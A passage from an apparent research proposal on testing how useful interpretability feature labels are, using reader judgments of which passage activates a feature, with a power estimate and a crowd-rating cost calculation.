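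A second part would test how useful the labels are. Readers would get a label and two passages, one with "don't stop" and one with "bus stop", and say which one activates the feature. With the label "stop", a literal reader would have to guess. If the matching label raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, a study with 100 independent answers for each label would detect the difference about 84% of the time. Readers could also match a label to one of two similar features, or choose a feature to suppress while the researchers measured the side effects.

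The ratings would be inexpensive. With three raters for every combination of feature, label and set of passages, people would read 27,000 passages in total, which would cost $108 at the $0.004 per picture that the crowd study paid. Reading a passage takes longer than looking at a picture, but even at ten times that price, the total would be about $1,100.
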